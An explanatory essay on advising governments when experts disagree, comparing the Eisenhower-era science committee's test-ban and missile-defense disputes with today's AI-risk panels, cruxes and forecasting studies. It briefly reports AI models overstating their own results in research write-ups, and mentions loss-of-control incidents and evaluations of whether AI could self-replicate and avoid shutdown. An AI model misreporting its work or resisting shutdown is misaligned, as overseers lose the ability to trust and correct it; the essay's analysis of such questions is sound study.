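# Advising governments when experts sharply disagree, from nuclear test bans to AI risk

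## Who advised presidents on nuclear weapons, and who advises governments on AI

Scientific advisers tell government officials what specialists know about a technical question, how sure they are, and sometimes what to do about it. Their work is hardest when the danger is mass death or worse and the specialists disagree. An official who cannot judge the physics or the computer science then has to choose whom to believe, or find a course that makes sense whoever is right. American presidents faced that problem from the late 1950s to the early 1970s over whether the United States could police a ban on nuclear tests and whether it could shoot down incoming nuclear missiles. Governments now face it over artificial intelligence (AI), and since 2023 they have set up international panels of experts to help.

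### The President's Science Advisory Committee

President Harry Truman created a Science Advisory Committee in 1951, but placed it in the Office of Defense Mobilization, several layers of bureaucracy below him. *Eisenhower, scientists, and Sputnik* (Rigden, 2007) recounts that he never asked the committee for advice and that its members came close to resigning together. On 4 October 1957, the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, which weighed 84 kilograms. The rocket worried American officials more than the satellite did, because a rocket powerful enough to launch it could carry a warhead to Western Europe and perhaps further.

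Eleven days later President Dwight Eisenhower met the committee and asked whether the Soviets were pulling ahead of American science. I. I. Rabi, the Columbia University physicist who chaired it, replied that they could soon do so, and urged him to appoint a science adviser. James Killian, president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), added that the adviser would need a committee to support him. Eisenhower gave Killian the job in early November. Later that month he moved the existing committee into the White House, enlarged it and renamed it the President's Science Advisory Committee, or PSAC. The members then chose Killian as their chairman.

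PSAC had eighteen members, scientists and engineers who served staggered four-year terms and met in Washington for two days a month. It ran no programs of its own. Panels of a few members and outside consultants did most of the work. Each panel studied one subject, heard from specialists in industry, universities and the agencies, and brought a detailed report to the full committee, which passed the findings on to the relevant parts of government. About half of these studies dealt with national security, according to the Eisenhower Library's *U.S. President's Science Advisory Committee* (1975), the archivists' guide to the committee's papers. In a memorandum to Killian eighteen months after its founding, the President's Science Advisory Committee (1959) listed thirty-seven major actions, on subjects from nuclear testing and submarine warfare to the technical plans of the Voice of America.

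Eisenhower already had plenty of technical advice, but much of it came from people with a program to defend. The Atomic Energy Commission built and tested the bombs, and the armed services competed for missiles. In *Advice and Dissent* (1974), the physicists Joel Primack and Frank von Hippel write that PSAC's main function was to give independent advice that could check the "sometimes self-serving recommendations" of the agencies. Eisenhower thought it worked, and near the end of his life he told Killian that his scientists had seemed "to be there to help the country and not to help themselves."

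Independent advisers still disagreed. In his introduction to Lester's *The Papers of the President's Science Advisory Committee, 1957-1961* (1986), the historian Alex Roland judges the Eisenhower years the clearest example of science advice at its best, but he also records that the committee split over how to verify a test ban. Later presidents relied on the committee less, and Richard Nixon abolished it in early 1973.

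### The dispute over policing a test ban

Nuclear tests in the open air spread radioactive fallout, and by 1957 a treaty to end testing had become one of Eisenhower's main goals. Opponents feared that the Soviet Union would test in secret while the United States kept its word, giving Moscow the lead in weapons. Much of the argument was therefore about how small a hidden explosion instruments outside the country could detect. A working group under the physicist Hans Bethe studied the question in early 1958, and the President's Science Advisory Committee (PSAC) came out in favor of a ban. Edward Teller, the weapons physicist who led the scientific opposition, argued that a country hiding its tests would have the advantage over those trying to detect them. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 did not settle the argument. It prohibited tests in the air, under water and in space but allowed them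 underground. *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996) explains that this was partly because governments thought the monitoring methods inadequate. More than 1,500 underground tests followed over the next three decades.

Weapons scientists measure the yield of an explosion in kilotons. One kiloton is the energy of 1,000 tons of TNT, and the Hiroshima bomb released about fifteen. A test in the open can be detected by its flash, sound and debris. Sealing a test deep underground hides these signs, and Brown and Bethe concluded in *Concealment and Detection of Nuclear Tests Underground* that seismic detection was the only method left. Seismic stations use instruments to record vibrations in the ground, often from sources thousands of kilometers away.

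Seismometers detect both earthquakes and underground nuclear explosions. The National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012) explains that the two produce different mixes of waves. An explosion pushes outward in all directions and produces strong P-waves, which push and pull the rock along their direction of travel and reach a station first. An earthquake usually comes from rock slipping past rock, which produces more S-waves and surface waves. S-waves shake the ground sideways and travel at about 60 percent of the speed of P-waves, while surface waves spread along the ground. For a large event, an analyst can compare the sizes of the different waves. For a small event, the surface waves can be lost in the earth's constant background tremor, leaving a distant station with little more than a faint P-wave that either source could have made.

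In 1958 the experts accepted only one way of telling an explosion from an earthquake. It used only the P-wave and relied on "first motion", the direction in which the ground first moves. An explosion should push the ground upward at every distant station, whereas an earthquake should pull it down at some of them. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Goal of Peace* explained to lay readers that the first movement is easily lost in the noise of the earth's crust. Western delegates to the 1958 technical talks in Geneva also pointed out that someone at a station could switch a few wires and make a push look like a pull, so they refused to depend on stations run by the country under suspicion.

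Small explosions are also hard to police because there are so many small earthquakes. Seismologists rate events by magnitude, a logarithmic scale on which each step down means a signal ten times weaker. By the National Research Council's count, about 21 seismic events a day exceed magnitude 4 worldwide, and about 210 exceed magnitude 3. For past underground tests above roughly one kiloton, it relates magnitude to yield by the formula

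magnitude = A + 0.75 × log₁₀(yield in kilotons),

where A depends mainly on how well the local rock carries the waves. A is 4.45 for the Soviet test site in eastern Kazakhstan and 4.05 for Nevada. A one-kiloton explosion thus registers as 4.45 at the Soviet site, while the same reading from Nevada would imply about 3.4 kilotons. Going from ten kilotons down to one lowers the magnitude by 0.75, and at ten times as many events per unit of magnitude, that means between five and six times as many natural events to rule out.

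Nobody had these figures when the dispute began. The only contained underground nuclear explosion before the Geneva talks was Rainier, a 1.7-kiloton shot in Nevada in September 1957, and around ten earthquakes a day produce waves of comparable size. A monitoring network's detection threshold is the smallest explosion it can reliably detect and locate. Policing a treaty also depends on the identification threshold, the smallest explosion the network can tell apart from an earthquake, which is often higher when the stations are far away. Identification was harder at the time. James Lay told the National Security Council in *Memorandum From Lay to the NSC* that the existing American network could detect an underground explosion of ten kilotons or more with 90 to 100 percent certainty, but could not identify it as nuclear. A country might also try to cheat by decoupling, which means setting off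 the bomb in a large underground cavity to muffle its seismic signal.

### The dispute over missile defense

Missile defense, usually called ABM (anti-ballistic missile) in the 1960s, meant destroying incoming warheads before they landed. The first American candidate was Nike-Zeus, an Army system of radars and nuclear-armed interceptors. A PSAC panel under Jerome Wiesner, an electrical engineer from MIT, heard from the laboratory developing it and from the Air Force staff working out how American missiles could get past such a defense. In its *Report of the AICBM Panel* (1959), the panel called the system "appallingly complex", though soundly designed, and expected it to cope with simple attacks. It doubted the system would cope as well with an enemy who tried to defeat it. By 1965 each Soviet missile might release several objects, perhaps very many, most of them decoys, and the system's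 antennas could survive only slight blast from a near miss. The panel wanted research to continue, but it put more faith in protecting American bombers and missiles by dispersing, hardening and hiding them. It declined to make any recommendation on large-scale production until someone settled the policy question of whether the system was for cities or for missile bases.

Other advisers disagreed. The Defense Science Board's *Report of the Task Force on Ballistic Missile Defense* (1966) covered the technical side of anti-ballistic missile (ABM) defense and added that there appeared to be a need to deploy it. The board was a Pentagon committee whose members came mainly from defense-related industries. The report also noted that the Soviet Union was by then building a defense of its own cities. According to the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents,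 critics objected that so complex a system would probably fail and that building it would push both sides to add warheads to get through. Engineering tests could help assess the first objection, but the second was a forecast about how governments would behave. In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the ABM Treaty, which ended the immediate contest by sharply limiting what either country could deploy.

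### The new panels on AI

No single committee on AI has close access to a head of government. The most prominent attempt at a shared assessment is the International AI Safety Report. Britain commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, to chair it after the AI Safety Summit of November 2023, and the first full edition appeared in January 2025. Nominees of thirty countries, the European Union, the United Nations and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development advise him. Under the procedures described in the UK Government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024), the contributors are to give an up-to-date account of the science of AI safety, work toward consensus, and explain where and why experts disagree.

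The United Nations created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. It has places for forty members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity, with no more than two from any one country or institution. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) calls for an annual "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts. The panel may not deal with military uses of AI, whereas about half of PSAC's studies concerned national security.

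The European Union's scientific panel is closer to an enforcement agency. The European Commission established it under the EU's AI Act and recruited sixty independent experts for renewable two-year terms. They alert the Commission's AI Office to systemic risks from general-purpose models and advise it on how to classify and evaluate those models. On 9 October 2026 the panel held a special meeting about incidents in which people had lost control of models, about whether overseers can still monitor what models do, and about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better ones.

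AI experts' main disagreements include how fast AI will improve, how dangerous it is, and what governments should do. Some researchers expect frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, to take over most AI research within a few years and so to improve faster and faster. Others expect limited supplies of chips and electricity, and the time that experiments take, to slow progress. Estimates of the chance that advanced AI causes a catastrophe range from negligible to more likely than not, and people who give similar estimates may have different disasters in mind. Policy proposals include halting the largest training runs, licensing developers, requiring outside tests, and leaving the industry mostly alone for fear of losing the benefits or letting a rival take the lead. Two experts who agree on the pace and the danger can still recommend opposite policies because they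 differ over how much to give up for safety.

Experiments could answer some of the questions in the nuclear disputes. For example, a government could set off a bomb of known yield and see which stations recorded it. AI researchers can test existing models, but no current test can settle what much stronger systems will do or how states and companies will respond to them.

### Forms of advice, and the order of the work

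A consensus report is a single text that all or nearly all members of a panel accept. Any disagreement among them shows only in the wording they have agreed on. A minority opinion is a statement attached to the panel's advice in which identified members explain where they differ and why. A panel can use both. Under the rules of the International AI Safety Report, the writers should try to reach consensus and may note dissenting views where differences remain.

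Officials can also arrange a contest in which experts on opposing sides must answer each other's arguments. Advocacy is advice that argues for one policy, in private or in public, and advocates may be careful scientists with good evidence. Killian, Rabi and Bethe argued privately for a test ban, telling Eisenhower that American weapons were ahead and that a ban would lock in the lead. Teller argued publicly against one.

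Whichever form the advice takes, an adviser has five jobs to do, roughly in this order:

1. Find out what the experts actually dispute, and look for the cruxes, the questions whose answers would change at least one side's view.
2. Choose the members of the panel, and decide how to treat rival advisers who are not on it.
3. Measure the range of opinion, where possible through expert elicitation, a structured procedure for asking experts for probabilities and combining or comparing their answers.
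4. Choose the form in which to present the advice, with an eye to how officials and the public will react to open disagreement.
5. Revise the advice when new evidence arrives.

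## Finding out what the experts disagree about

In January 1958 the President's Science Advisory Committee's five-member panel on disarmament, headed by Caryl Haskins, met to work out what the government needed to know about a nuclear test ban. According to the committee, the panel asked for studies of what the United States would lose if all testing stopped, what the Soviet Union would lose, and whether anyone could monitor a halt. It did not try to settle whether a ban was a good idea. The National Security Council heard the panel's proposal on 6 January, and Eisenhower ordered the studies.

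An adviser facing divided experts has to do the same kind of sorting, because people who disagree about a policy may be disagreeing about different things. Some of their questions can be answered with instruments, records or experiments, such as how many earthquakes of a given size occur in the Soviet Union each year. If two seismologists give different numbers, the adviser can ask them to compare data, or can pay for a better instrument. Other questions are forecasts that can't be settled by measurement today, such as whether Soviet leaders would risk a secret test. For these, the adviser can ask each expert for a probability and the reasons behind it, report the range, and later check who was right.

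Experts also disagree on judgments of value or strategy, such as how sure a country must be of catching a cheat before it gives up testing. More earthquake data cannot answer that question, and physicists have no special authority over it. The officials who will answer for the result should decide it, and the adviser's duty is to show them that they are making a choice and explain the likely downsides of each option. Strategic judgments are the messiest because they usually combine forecasts of what a rival will do with a view of which risks are worth running.

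### The Bethe report

Hans Bethe chaired the eleven-member working group that carried out the studies. Its members came from the two weapons laboratories, the Air Force, the Pentagon, the Atomic Energy Commission, the CIA and PSAC. When Bethe (1958) sent the report to Killian on 27 March, he wrote in his covering letter that all the members agreed with it.

The National Security Council Ad Hoc Working Group firmly concluded that a practical monitoring system could detect and identify nuclear explosions in the Soviet Union and China, except for some small ones underground. It would need about 70 observation stations inside the two countries, mobile teams with immediate access to any suspicious site, and the right to fly over parts of both countries on certain occasions. About 30 more stations would cover remote parts of the world. The group expected the network to take two years to become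 fully operational.

The exception for small underground tests rested on an estimate of how many earth disturbances analysts would be unable to identify. About 2,500 disturbances at or above a certain size occurred each year in the Soviet Union and China. With about 45 seismic stations properly placed inside the Soviet Union, analysts could positively identify about 88 percent of them as earthquakes, leaving about 300 a year that might be bombs. Above a larger size, only about 35 a year would remain in doubt. Censors have deleted both sizes from the published text, but the results show that whether a ban could be policed depended on how small an explosion the government cared about.

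Inspectors would have to visit the site of each unexplained disturbance. To prove that it had been a nuclear test, they would have to drill for radioactive samples, and the group warned that even with free access, inspectors would have trouble finding the right spot.

The group also acknowledged a weakness in its figures, which described the strength of seismic signals rather than the power of bombs. An explosion in compressible material might pass less of its energy into the surrounding ground than the Rainier test had, and so look smaller than it was. This was a measurement problem that could be solved by setting off more bombs in different kinds of ground, but a ban would stop those experiments. The members therefore wanted future American test series to include such shots, and suggested that any international control authority carry out controlled nuclear tests of its own.

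The report's one separate opinion came from the CIA's member, Herbert Scoville. He thought that far fewer stations, backed by inspection teams on the ground, would make detection likely enough to deter the Soviets from any significant program of secret testing, though they would not guarantee that the United States could detect and prove a very small underground test. He also saw no need for flights over the Soviet Union to sample the air.

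Scoville and his colleagues did not disagree about seismology. The others had designed a network to give a high probability of detecting and identifying every shot above a chosen size, though they conceded that enforcement might not require so much. It might be sufficient that the Soviets could not afford the risk of being caught, and that risk would grow quickly if a new weapon needed several tests. If each test has a probability *p* of detection, and the tests are independent, the chance of catching at least one of *n* tests is

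1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

A network with only a 30 percent chance of detecting any one test would then have an 83 percent chance of detecting at least one in a series of five. Assuming independence overstates the network's chances, because a cheat who had found a good hiding place could use it again. The group also cited a December 1957 intelligence estimate that the Soviets would probably renounce the halt openly and blame the West if they badly needed to test and the risk of detection was reasonably high.

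The choice between 70 stations and Scoville's smaller number therefore depended partly on a forecast of how Soviet leaders would weigh the risk and partly on a judgment of how much certainty the United States ought to demand. Killian's staff recognized this by the summer. In *Memorandum From Keeny to Goodpaster*, Keeny sent one of Eisenhower's closest aides a list of policy questions, including how reliable detection had to be for a system to count as "safeguarded". The staff wanted officials to examine such questions before weighing the arguments for and against a ban.

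Officials were still arguing about it the following March. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) describes a meeting at which Christian Herter, the acting secretary of state, said that Eisenhower wanted only "a reasonable level of deterrence". John McCone, who had become chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, objected that this was a "new concept". Two State Department officials replied that it had been part of the government's thinking since the negotiations began. Estimates of Soviet earthquakes had changed in the meantime, and would change again, but McCone could not have worked out from any estimate how much deterrence was reasonable.

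Bethe's group could not agree on the question that mattered most to the Pentagon, which was whether a halt to testing would leave the United States better or worse off militarily. Its members did agree on much of the underlying assessment. They expected the United States to be ahead in nearly every weight class of warhead by the end of 1958, while the Soviets would probably have warheads that met most of their major military needs. If both sides went on testing, both would approach the same practical limits. But the United States needed more from its warheads. For example, an American submarine-launched missile had to fly twice as far as a Soviet one to cover comparable territory, so a light warhead was worth more to the Americans.

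The group blamed the impasse on lack of time. It had not examined how far better missiles or different strategies could make up for less refined warheads, and it urged the Defense Department to study this at once. Such studies would have helped, but they might not have been enough to end the impasse. The members also disagreed about the military importance of small "clean" battlefield weapons, which were designed to produce little fallout. Their importance depended on what kind of war one expected to fight.

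### What PSAC added at Ramey

The Bethe report went to the National Security Council on 28 March. PSAC later said it came "without recommendations", though it did contain a small one: the group considered it undesirable to stop testing before the end of Hardtack, the American test series planned for that year. PSAC met from 8 to 10 April at Ramey Air Force Base in Puerto Rico to discuss the report's implications, and this time it recommended a policy. It concluded that a halt to testing would leave the United States technically superior for at least several years, a position the country could not otherwise maintain. It was therefore "greatly to the technical advantage" of the United States, PSAC argued, to get a satisfactory agreement as soon as possible after Hardtack. On 17 April Killian sent PSAC's report to the cabinet committee preparing for a summit conference.

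PSAC had the same evidence about warheads as Bethe's group, which had failed to agree. PSAC could reach a conclusion because it also assumed that the American lead over the Soviet Union mattered more than the absolute quality of American warheads. Keeny's colleagues stated this premise openly in the papers he forwarded, writing that further tests would make American weapons stronger "in an absolute sense" but would not increase the country's relative strength and might even reduce it. Anyone who accepts that, and who expects the Soviet Union to catch up if testing continues, has a good reason to stop while the United States is ahead. But someone who thinks American forces need warheads that do not yet exist can accept every figure in the Bethe report and still want to continue testing.

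The committee had also looked beyond warheads. *Letter From John Foster Dulles to Eisenhower* (Dulles, 1958) enclosed the record of a meeting on 26 April at which Killian explained the committee's reasoning. Its members worried that the Soviet Union, which was ahead in ballistic missiles, might soon call for a ban on missile tests, and they thought quick American action on nuclear tests would make it harder for the Soviets to link the two. They also questioned whether the country needed five more years of testing for "marginal improvements". It was reasonable for the president's advisers to consider these things, but "technical advantage" was a misleading name for the result, which rested on a forecast of Soviet diplomacy and a view of which improvements were worth having.

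PSAC's summary of its work, written a year later, mentions neither a vote nor a dissenter at Ramey, and Killian mentioned no dissenter on 26 April. That does not prove the members were unanimous, because the summary is a list of major actions and its writers had little reason to record dissent. Bethe's group is a reason for caution. His letter reported that everyone concurred, but a footnote in the report directed readers to Scoville's separate views. An official who read only the letter would have missed the most useful disagreement in the document.

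At the April meeting, Lewis Strauss, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, and Donald Quarles of the Defense Department opposed Killian. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles presided, and his outside advisers on disarmament, including Robert Lovett, John McCloy and General Walter Bedell Smith, listened and then joined in. Killian, Strauss and Quarles all accepted that the United States would have the better warheads at the end of Hardtack. They and the others disagreed about several kinds of questions, and the record is detailed enough to separate them.

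| Question | Positions on 26 April 1958 | Kind | What could help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would firing nuclear-armed interceptors overhead cause dangerous radiation? | Strauss: his medical advisers thought too many bursts would. Killian: PSAC's study found that even firing all of them would not. | Measurement | Compare the two sets of calculations |
| Would the Soviet Union accept adequate inspection? | Lovett and Smith: no. Dulles: stop testing for one or two years, and resume if no effective system is working by then. | Forecast | Make the offer |
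| Would a halt improve America's standing abroad? | Dulles: without some such step, the country might lose Japan, Germany and Britain. Strauss and Quarles: doubtful. | Forecast | Ask allied governments; look at earlier peace initiatives |
| Is a lead over the Soviets enough? | Killian: it makes further testing hard to justify. Quarles: no, because American needs are different. | Strategy | Study substitutes for better warheads, then decide |
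| Are a few monitoring stations worth having? | Strauss: the Soviets will bargain 70 down to 10 or fewer. McCloy: even 10 would be worthwhile. | Value | Say what the stations are for |

In the last exchange, McCloy valued the ten stations for the political gain of getting the Soviet Union to accept any inspection at all. He did not claim that they would catch more tests than Strauss supposed, so the disagreement was not about seismology.

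### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

The same sorting helps with one of the most important open questions about AI, which is whether it has begun to speed up AI research. Once it does, governments will have less time to respond than past trends suggest. In the autumn of 2026, well-informed people gave answers that seem to contradict each other, even though the question sounds like a simple matter of measurement.

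In October, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress (Decrypt, 2026, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but a human still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes, and the company's internal index of model capabilities had risen at a steady rate. Its Gemini 4 Argon model had scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organizational investment. Then, in an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains (The News International, 2026, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*).

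Other researchers had been testing parts of the process. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) studied "research taste", the ability to choose informative experiments. They gave Claude Opus 5.5 eight open-ended AI research tasks. Claude designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, while a fixed coding agent ran them. It used experimental computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempt on each task, from a pool of 24 experts. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, the research group Epoch AI (2026) gave two models the harder task of inventing a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups.

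The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, estimated in its November 2026 *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was already speeding up research at one lab. This estimate was the group's main evidence that AI could replace the best human researchers sooner than it had previously forecast.

Much of the apparent conflict arises because the groups measured different things. TasteVal tests how well a model chooses experiments on tasks it is given, while Epoch's test measures whether it can invent a method. A model, like some human scientists, can be excellent at using a research budget and still fail to come up with the next good idea. The tests also used different models, which matters because models are improving quickly. Jaffe and Sherburn found that efficiency on their tasks had doubled about every three months since December 2025. Epoch also tried two newer models,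 which did better but didn't fully solve the task. Those models had already been exposed to the human method, so their results are weaker evidence about invention.

A large gain on one part of the work can also produce a small gain overall. Suppose that a fraction *f* of a project's time goes into a task that AI makes *s* times faster, and that nothing else changes. The whole project then speeds up by a factor of

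1 / [(1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*].

If coding takes a third of a project's time and AI makes it ten times faster, the whole project goes about 1.4 times faster. Even if coding took no time at all, the project would go only 1.5 times faster. TasteVal's 2.3 becomes 1.4 for a lab that spends half its time waiting for experiments, if better choices shorten that wait in proportion. These fractions are invented and real projects are less tidy, but the examples show how a researcher who watches AI do an afternoon's work in minutes and a manager who sees a steady trend can both be reporting accurately.

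DeepMind's index measures something different again, whether progress is faster than it used to be. An official may instead want to know how much slower progress would be without AI. If each advance is harder to find than the last, a lab could need more and more help from AI just to keep progressing at the same rate. Kavukcuoglu could then be right that self-improvement matters a great deal to a lab whose rate of progress has not changed. It would be too generous to assume he meant this, though. The October report attributed the lab's above-trend result to computing power and investment, while he called self-improvement a major cause of its recent gains. An adviser should ask the company which gains each statement refers to, and what changed in the weeks between them.

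The AI Futures Project's estimate covered one lab, so it could be right even if DeepMind had seen no speed-up. But using that estimate to predict when AI will replace the best human researchers requires a forecast. The forecast depends on whether AI will progress at invention as it has at coding, and on whether computing power or the time that experiments take will become the bottleneck. People who accept the same estimate of today's speed-up can disagree about both questions.

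Two kinds of study would narrow the dispute. Labs could randomly assign comparable research projects to teams with and without the latest AI tools, then compare how much the resulting models improve. This would directly measure the missing counterfactual, which is how much progress the labs would make without those tools, but only the labs could run the study, and outsiders would need access to check the results. Epoch's test could also be repeated on each new generation of models, each time using a human method too recent to be in the models' training data. People who expect new ideas to be a bottleneck would have to reconsider if models began to match the human inventors, as would people who expect rapid automation if several generations in a row failed.

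### How much can a crux settle?

A repeated test of that kind may be a crux, because its result ought to change at least one side's mind. The most careful attempt to find cruxes in the wider dispute over AI risk is *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger, Morris and colleagues, of the Forecasting Research Institute, 2024). It describes an adversarial collaboration, in which people on opposing sides work together to find out why they disagree.

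One study recruited 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe (human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse) by 2100. The concerned participants were all specialists in relevant fields, while most of the skeptics were "superforecasters", people with unusually good records in forecasting tournaments. The concerned group put the probability at 20 percent, more than 160 times the skeptics' 0.12 percent. The participants read and discussed each other's arguments, then looked for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would most change their estimates for 2100.

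Neither group moved much toward the other. One of the best questions they found was whether independent evaluators would conclude that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The researchers calculated that learning the answer to one of the top questions would narrow the gap by only about one percentage point out of twenty.

It helps to see why a good question can do so little. An expert's present estimate has to equal the average of what she would believe after each possible answer, weighted by how likely she thinks each answer is:

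P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe | yes) × P(yes) + P(catastrophe | no) × P(no).

A question can be a crux for each side without its answer bringing the sides together. In an invented example, a concerned expert whose estimate is 20 percent thinks "yes" and "no" equally likely, and would move to 25 percent on a yes and 15 percent on a no. A skeptic whose estimate is 0.12 percent gives "yes" a one-in-ten chance, and would move to 0.3 percent on a yes and 0.1 percent on a no. The question is clearly important to the skeptic, because a yes would more than double his estimate. But a yes would also widen the gap between the two experts from about 20 percentage points to nearly 25, and a no would still leave them about 15 points apart.

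The participants disagreed mainly about the long run and about how to reason when there is little precedent. Misunderstandings and different expectations for the years before 2030 explained less of their disagreement. Skeptics tended to treat extinction as an extraordinary claim that needed strong evidence. The more worried participants thought building something more capable than humans was dangerous unless someone could show otherwise. This is close to a disagreement about the burden of proof, and no evaluation due by 2030 is likely to settle it.

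The experts' answers depended surprisingly heavily on how the danger was defined. The researchers also asked about the next thousand years, and about a broader set of harms that included major declines in population and very low well-being as well as extinction. The skeptics' median on this question was 30 percent, and the concerned group's was 40 percent. So although the skeptics thought AI was very unlikely to end civilization within the century, they were far from thinking it harmless.

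One should not rely on the exact probabilities. Twenty-two people chosen because they disagreed cannot represent AI experts in general, and the models available when they did this work in 2023 were far weaker than today's. But the study gives reason to doubt that a few weeks of honest discussion and one well-chosen test will bring experts to agree. An adviser who has found the best available crux should also estimate how much resolving it could narrow the disagreement.

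### Agreement between people who expect different futures

Opponents can also write down what they already agree on. In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates AI research and transforms the world within a few years. The same month the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* that AI would spread slowly through the economy, as electricity and the internet had. Later that year members of both camps wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* for the magazine *Asterisk*.

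They agreed that AI would be a normal technology until the arrival of what they called strong AGI, roughly a system that can match capable people at every kind of task. They also agreed that such a system would not be normal if it were built and deployed in the near future. This made their dispute much more precise, because they largely disagreed about whether and when such systems would come, rather than about how to regard the chatbots of 2025. Both sides accepted that nobody had solved the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue the goals their developers intend, and both expected AI to be at least as important as the internet.

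The two sides also agreed on some policies. They supported transparency, auditing and reporting by AI companies, and wanted governments to build the capacity to follow what the industry was doing. Both thought that a secret intelligence explosion, in which a company's AI rapidly improved itself out of public view, would be bad, and that governments should watch for one. Measures like these are an obvious place to start for an official who cannot tell which side is right.

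The agreed measures are also the easy ones to support. Nearly everyone likes transparency in general, but agreement is harder once someone has to decide which secrets a company must disclose or what happens when an audit finds a problem. The hard policy choices are about how much economic benefit to give up to lower a risk that one side considers urgent and the other remote, and the writers did not have to agree on that. A statement of common ground also represents only the views of the people who wrote it. An adviser can use it to avoid reopening settled questions, but should ask the writers how far they would go on each measure before telling a minister that the experts agree.

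### When a value dispute sounds technical

People with strong views on a policy have good reasons to argue about technical matters instead. Numbers sound impartial, and an official may find "the system will not work" easier to accept than "I do not want the treaty". Many people do this without noticing. An adviser can find out whether an expert's recommendation depends on a disputed fact by asking whether it would change if the other side were right about that fact.

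Quarles had in effect answered this question by April 1958. The Defense Department opposed a halt unless it brought important gains in other areas of arms control, because American needs differed from Soviet ones. Even perfect seismometers would not have met that objection, so a year spent improving the earthquake figures would not have won him over. The question is also useful for supporters. McCloy would have accepted ten stations for the political precedent, which suggests that a somewhat worse detection estimate would not have put him off. Lovett, by contrast, wanted an agreement only if it included adequate inspection, so evidence about what the Soviets would accept could well have mattered to him.

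Advisers should be wary of words such as "adequate", "significant" and "safe" when nobody has attached a number to them. Two seismologists who agree that a network has a 60 percent chance of detecting a two-kiloton test may still disagree about whether it is adequate. The adviser can address this by asking each side, before the next results come in, what chance of detecting what size of explosion would satisfy it. The network can then be measured against the answers. If one side raises its requirement every time the instruments improve, it was probably objecting for some other reason all along.

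A change of objection is weaker evidence than it seems that someone is hunting for reasons to object. At the April meeting, Strauss complained that there would be gaps in the range of American warheads. Killian replied that there would be a warhead for Nike-Zeus. Strauss answered that it would not be clean, and that his medical advisers feared the radiation from too many air bursts. Whatever Strauss's motives were, this was a productive technical argument, because it had moved from a broad claim about military needs to a narrow one that physicists and doctors could check, and Killian's committee had already done a calculation.

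The same questions work for AI. Suppose one adviser wants to restrict the automation of AI research now and another thinks the evidence of a speed-up is too weak. The official should ask the second how large a speed-up would be enough, and ask the first whether a well-run trial that found no speed-up would change the advice. If the second names a figure, such as 50 percent, and the first says yes, a trial is worth paying for. If no trial result would change either adviser's mind, they disagree about how much progress to give up for safety, and the official will have to decide that without waiting for the data.

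## Choosing panel members and dealing with rival advisers

Such questions help only if the official can ask people who would answer them differently. In the summer of 1957, Eisenhower was hearing about nuclear testing mostly from one side. Lewis Strauss was both chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission and the president's special assistant on atomic energy, so he ran the bomb program and also controlled much of what the president learned about it.

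### Insiders, outsiders and camps

People from laboratories with a stake in the decision know things that nobody has published. In the 1950s they knew what the next warhead might do and which designs had failed, but their budgets, careers and years of work also depended on the answer. Outsiders can call a program a waste of money without losing their jobs, but their knowledge may be out of date. The best outsiders are often former insiders, such as Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical physicists at Los Alamos during the Second World War. Such people are always scarce, and they tend to bring old quarrels with them.

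Whoever sets up the panel may also want to give each camp a fair number of seats. The losing side then can't complain that nobody heard it, and members of each camp will look for flaws in the other's arguments. But if 95% of specialists agree, an evenly split panel misleads the official about how divided the field is. Members who owe their seats to a camp also have a reason to stay loyal to it.

Choosing the best specialists regardless of camp avoids these problems, but specialists who trained in the same few places tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose each member's estimate of some quantity has a typical error σ, and the errors of any two members have correlation ρ. The typical error of the average of *n* estimates is then

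σ × √[ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*].

If the correlation between members' errors is 0.5, expanding a panel from 10 members to 40 cuts the error of their average estimate only from 0.74σ to 0.72σ, where σ is the standard deviation of a single member's error. Ten members with a correlation of 0.2 have an error of 0.53σ, so a small panel of people who think differently can be much more accurate than a large one from a single school. This assumes that all the members are equally good, which is a big assumption, since adding a crank would also lower the correlation. The calculation applies only to questions that have a right answer.

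Leaders must also decide whether to take advice through one channel or several. With one channel, someone has to reconcile conflicting claims before the leader sees them, and the leader's decision depends less on who spoke last. With several, no single aide can keep unwelcome advice from reaching the leader. Eisenhower's advisers fought over this question for more than a year.

### The rivals for Eisenhower's ear

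On 24 June 1957 Strauss brought Edward Teller and Ernest Lawrence to the White House. Lawrence, a Nobel Prize-winning physicist, had founded the Livermore weapons laboratory with Teller. They promised Eisenhower that with more testing they could build "clean" bombs that produced almost no fallout. Fallout was the main public objection to testing, and they presented it as a reason to continue. No scientist who favored a ban was there to ask how clean the bombs would be, or how soon they would be ready.

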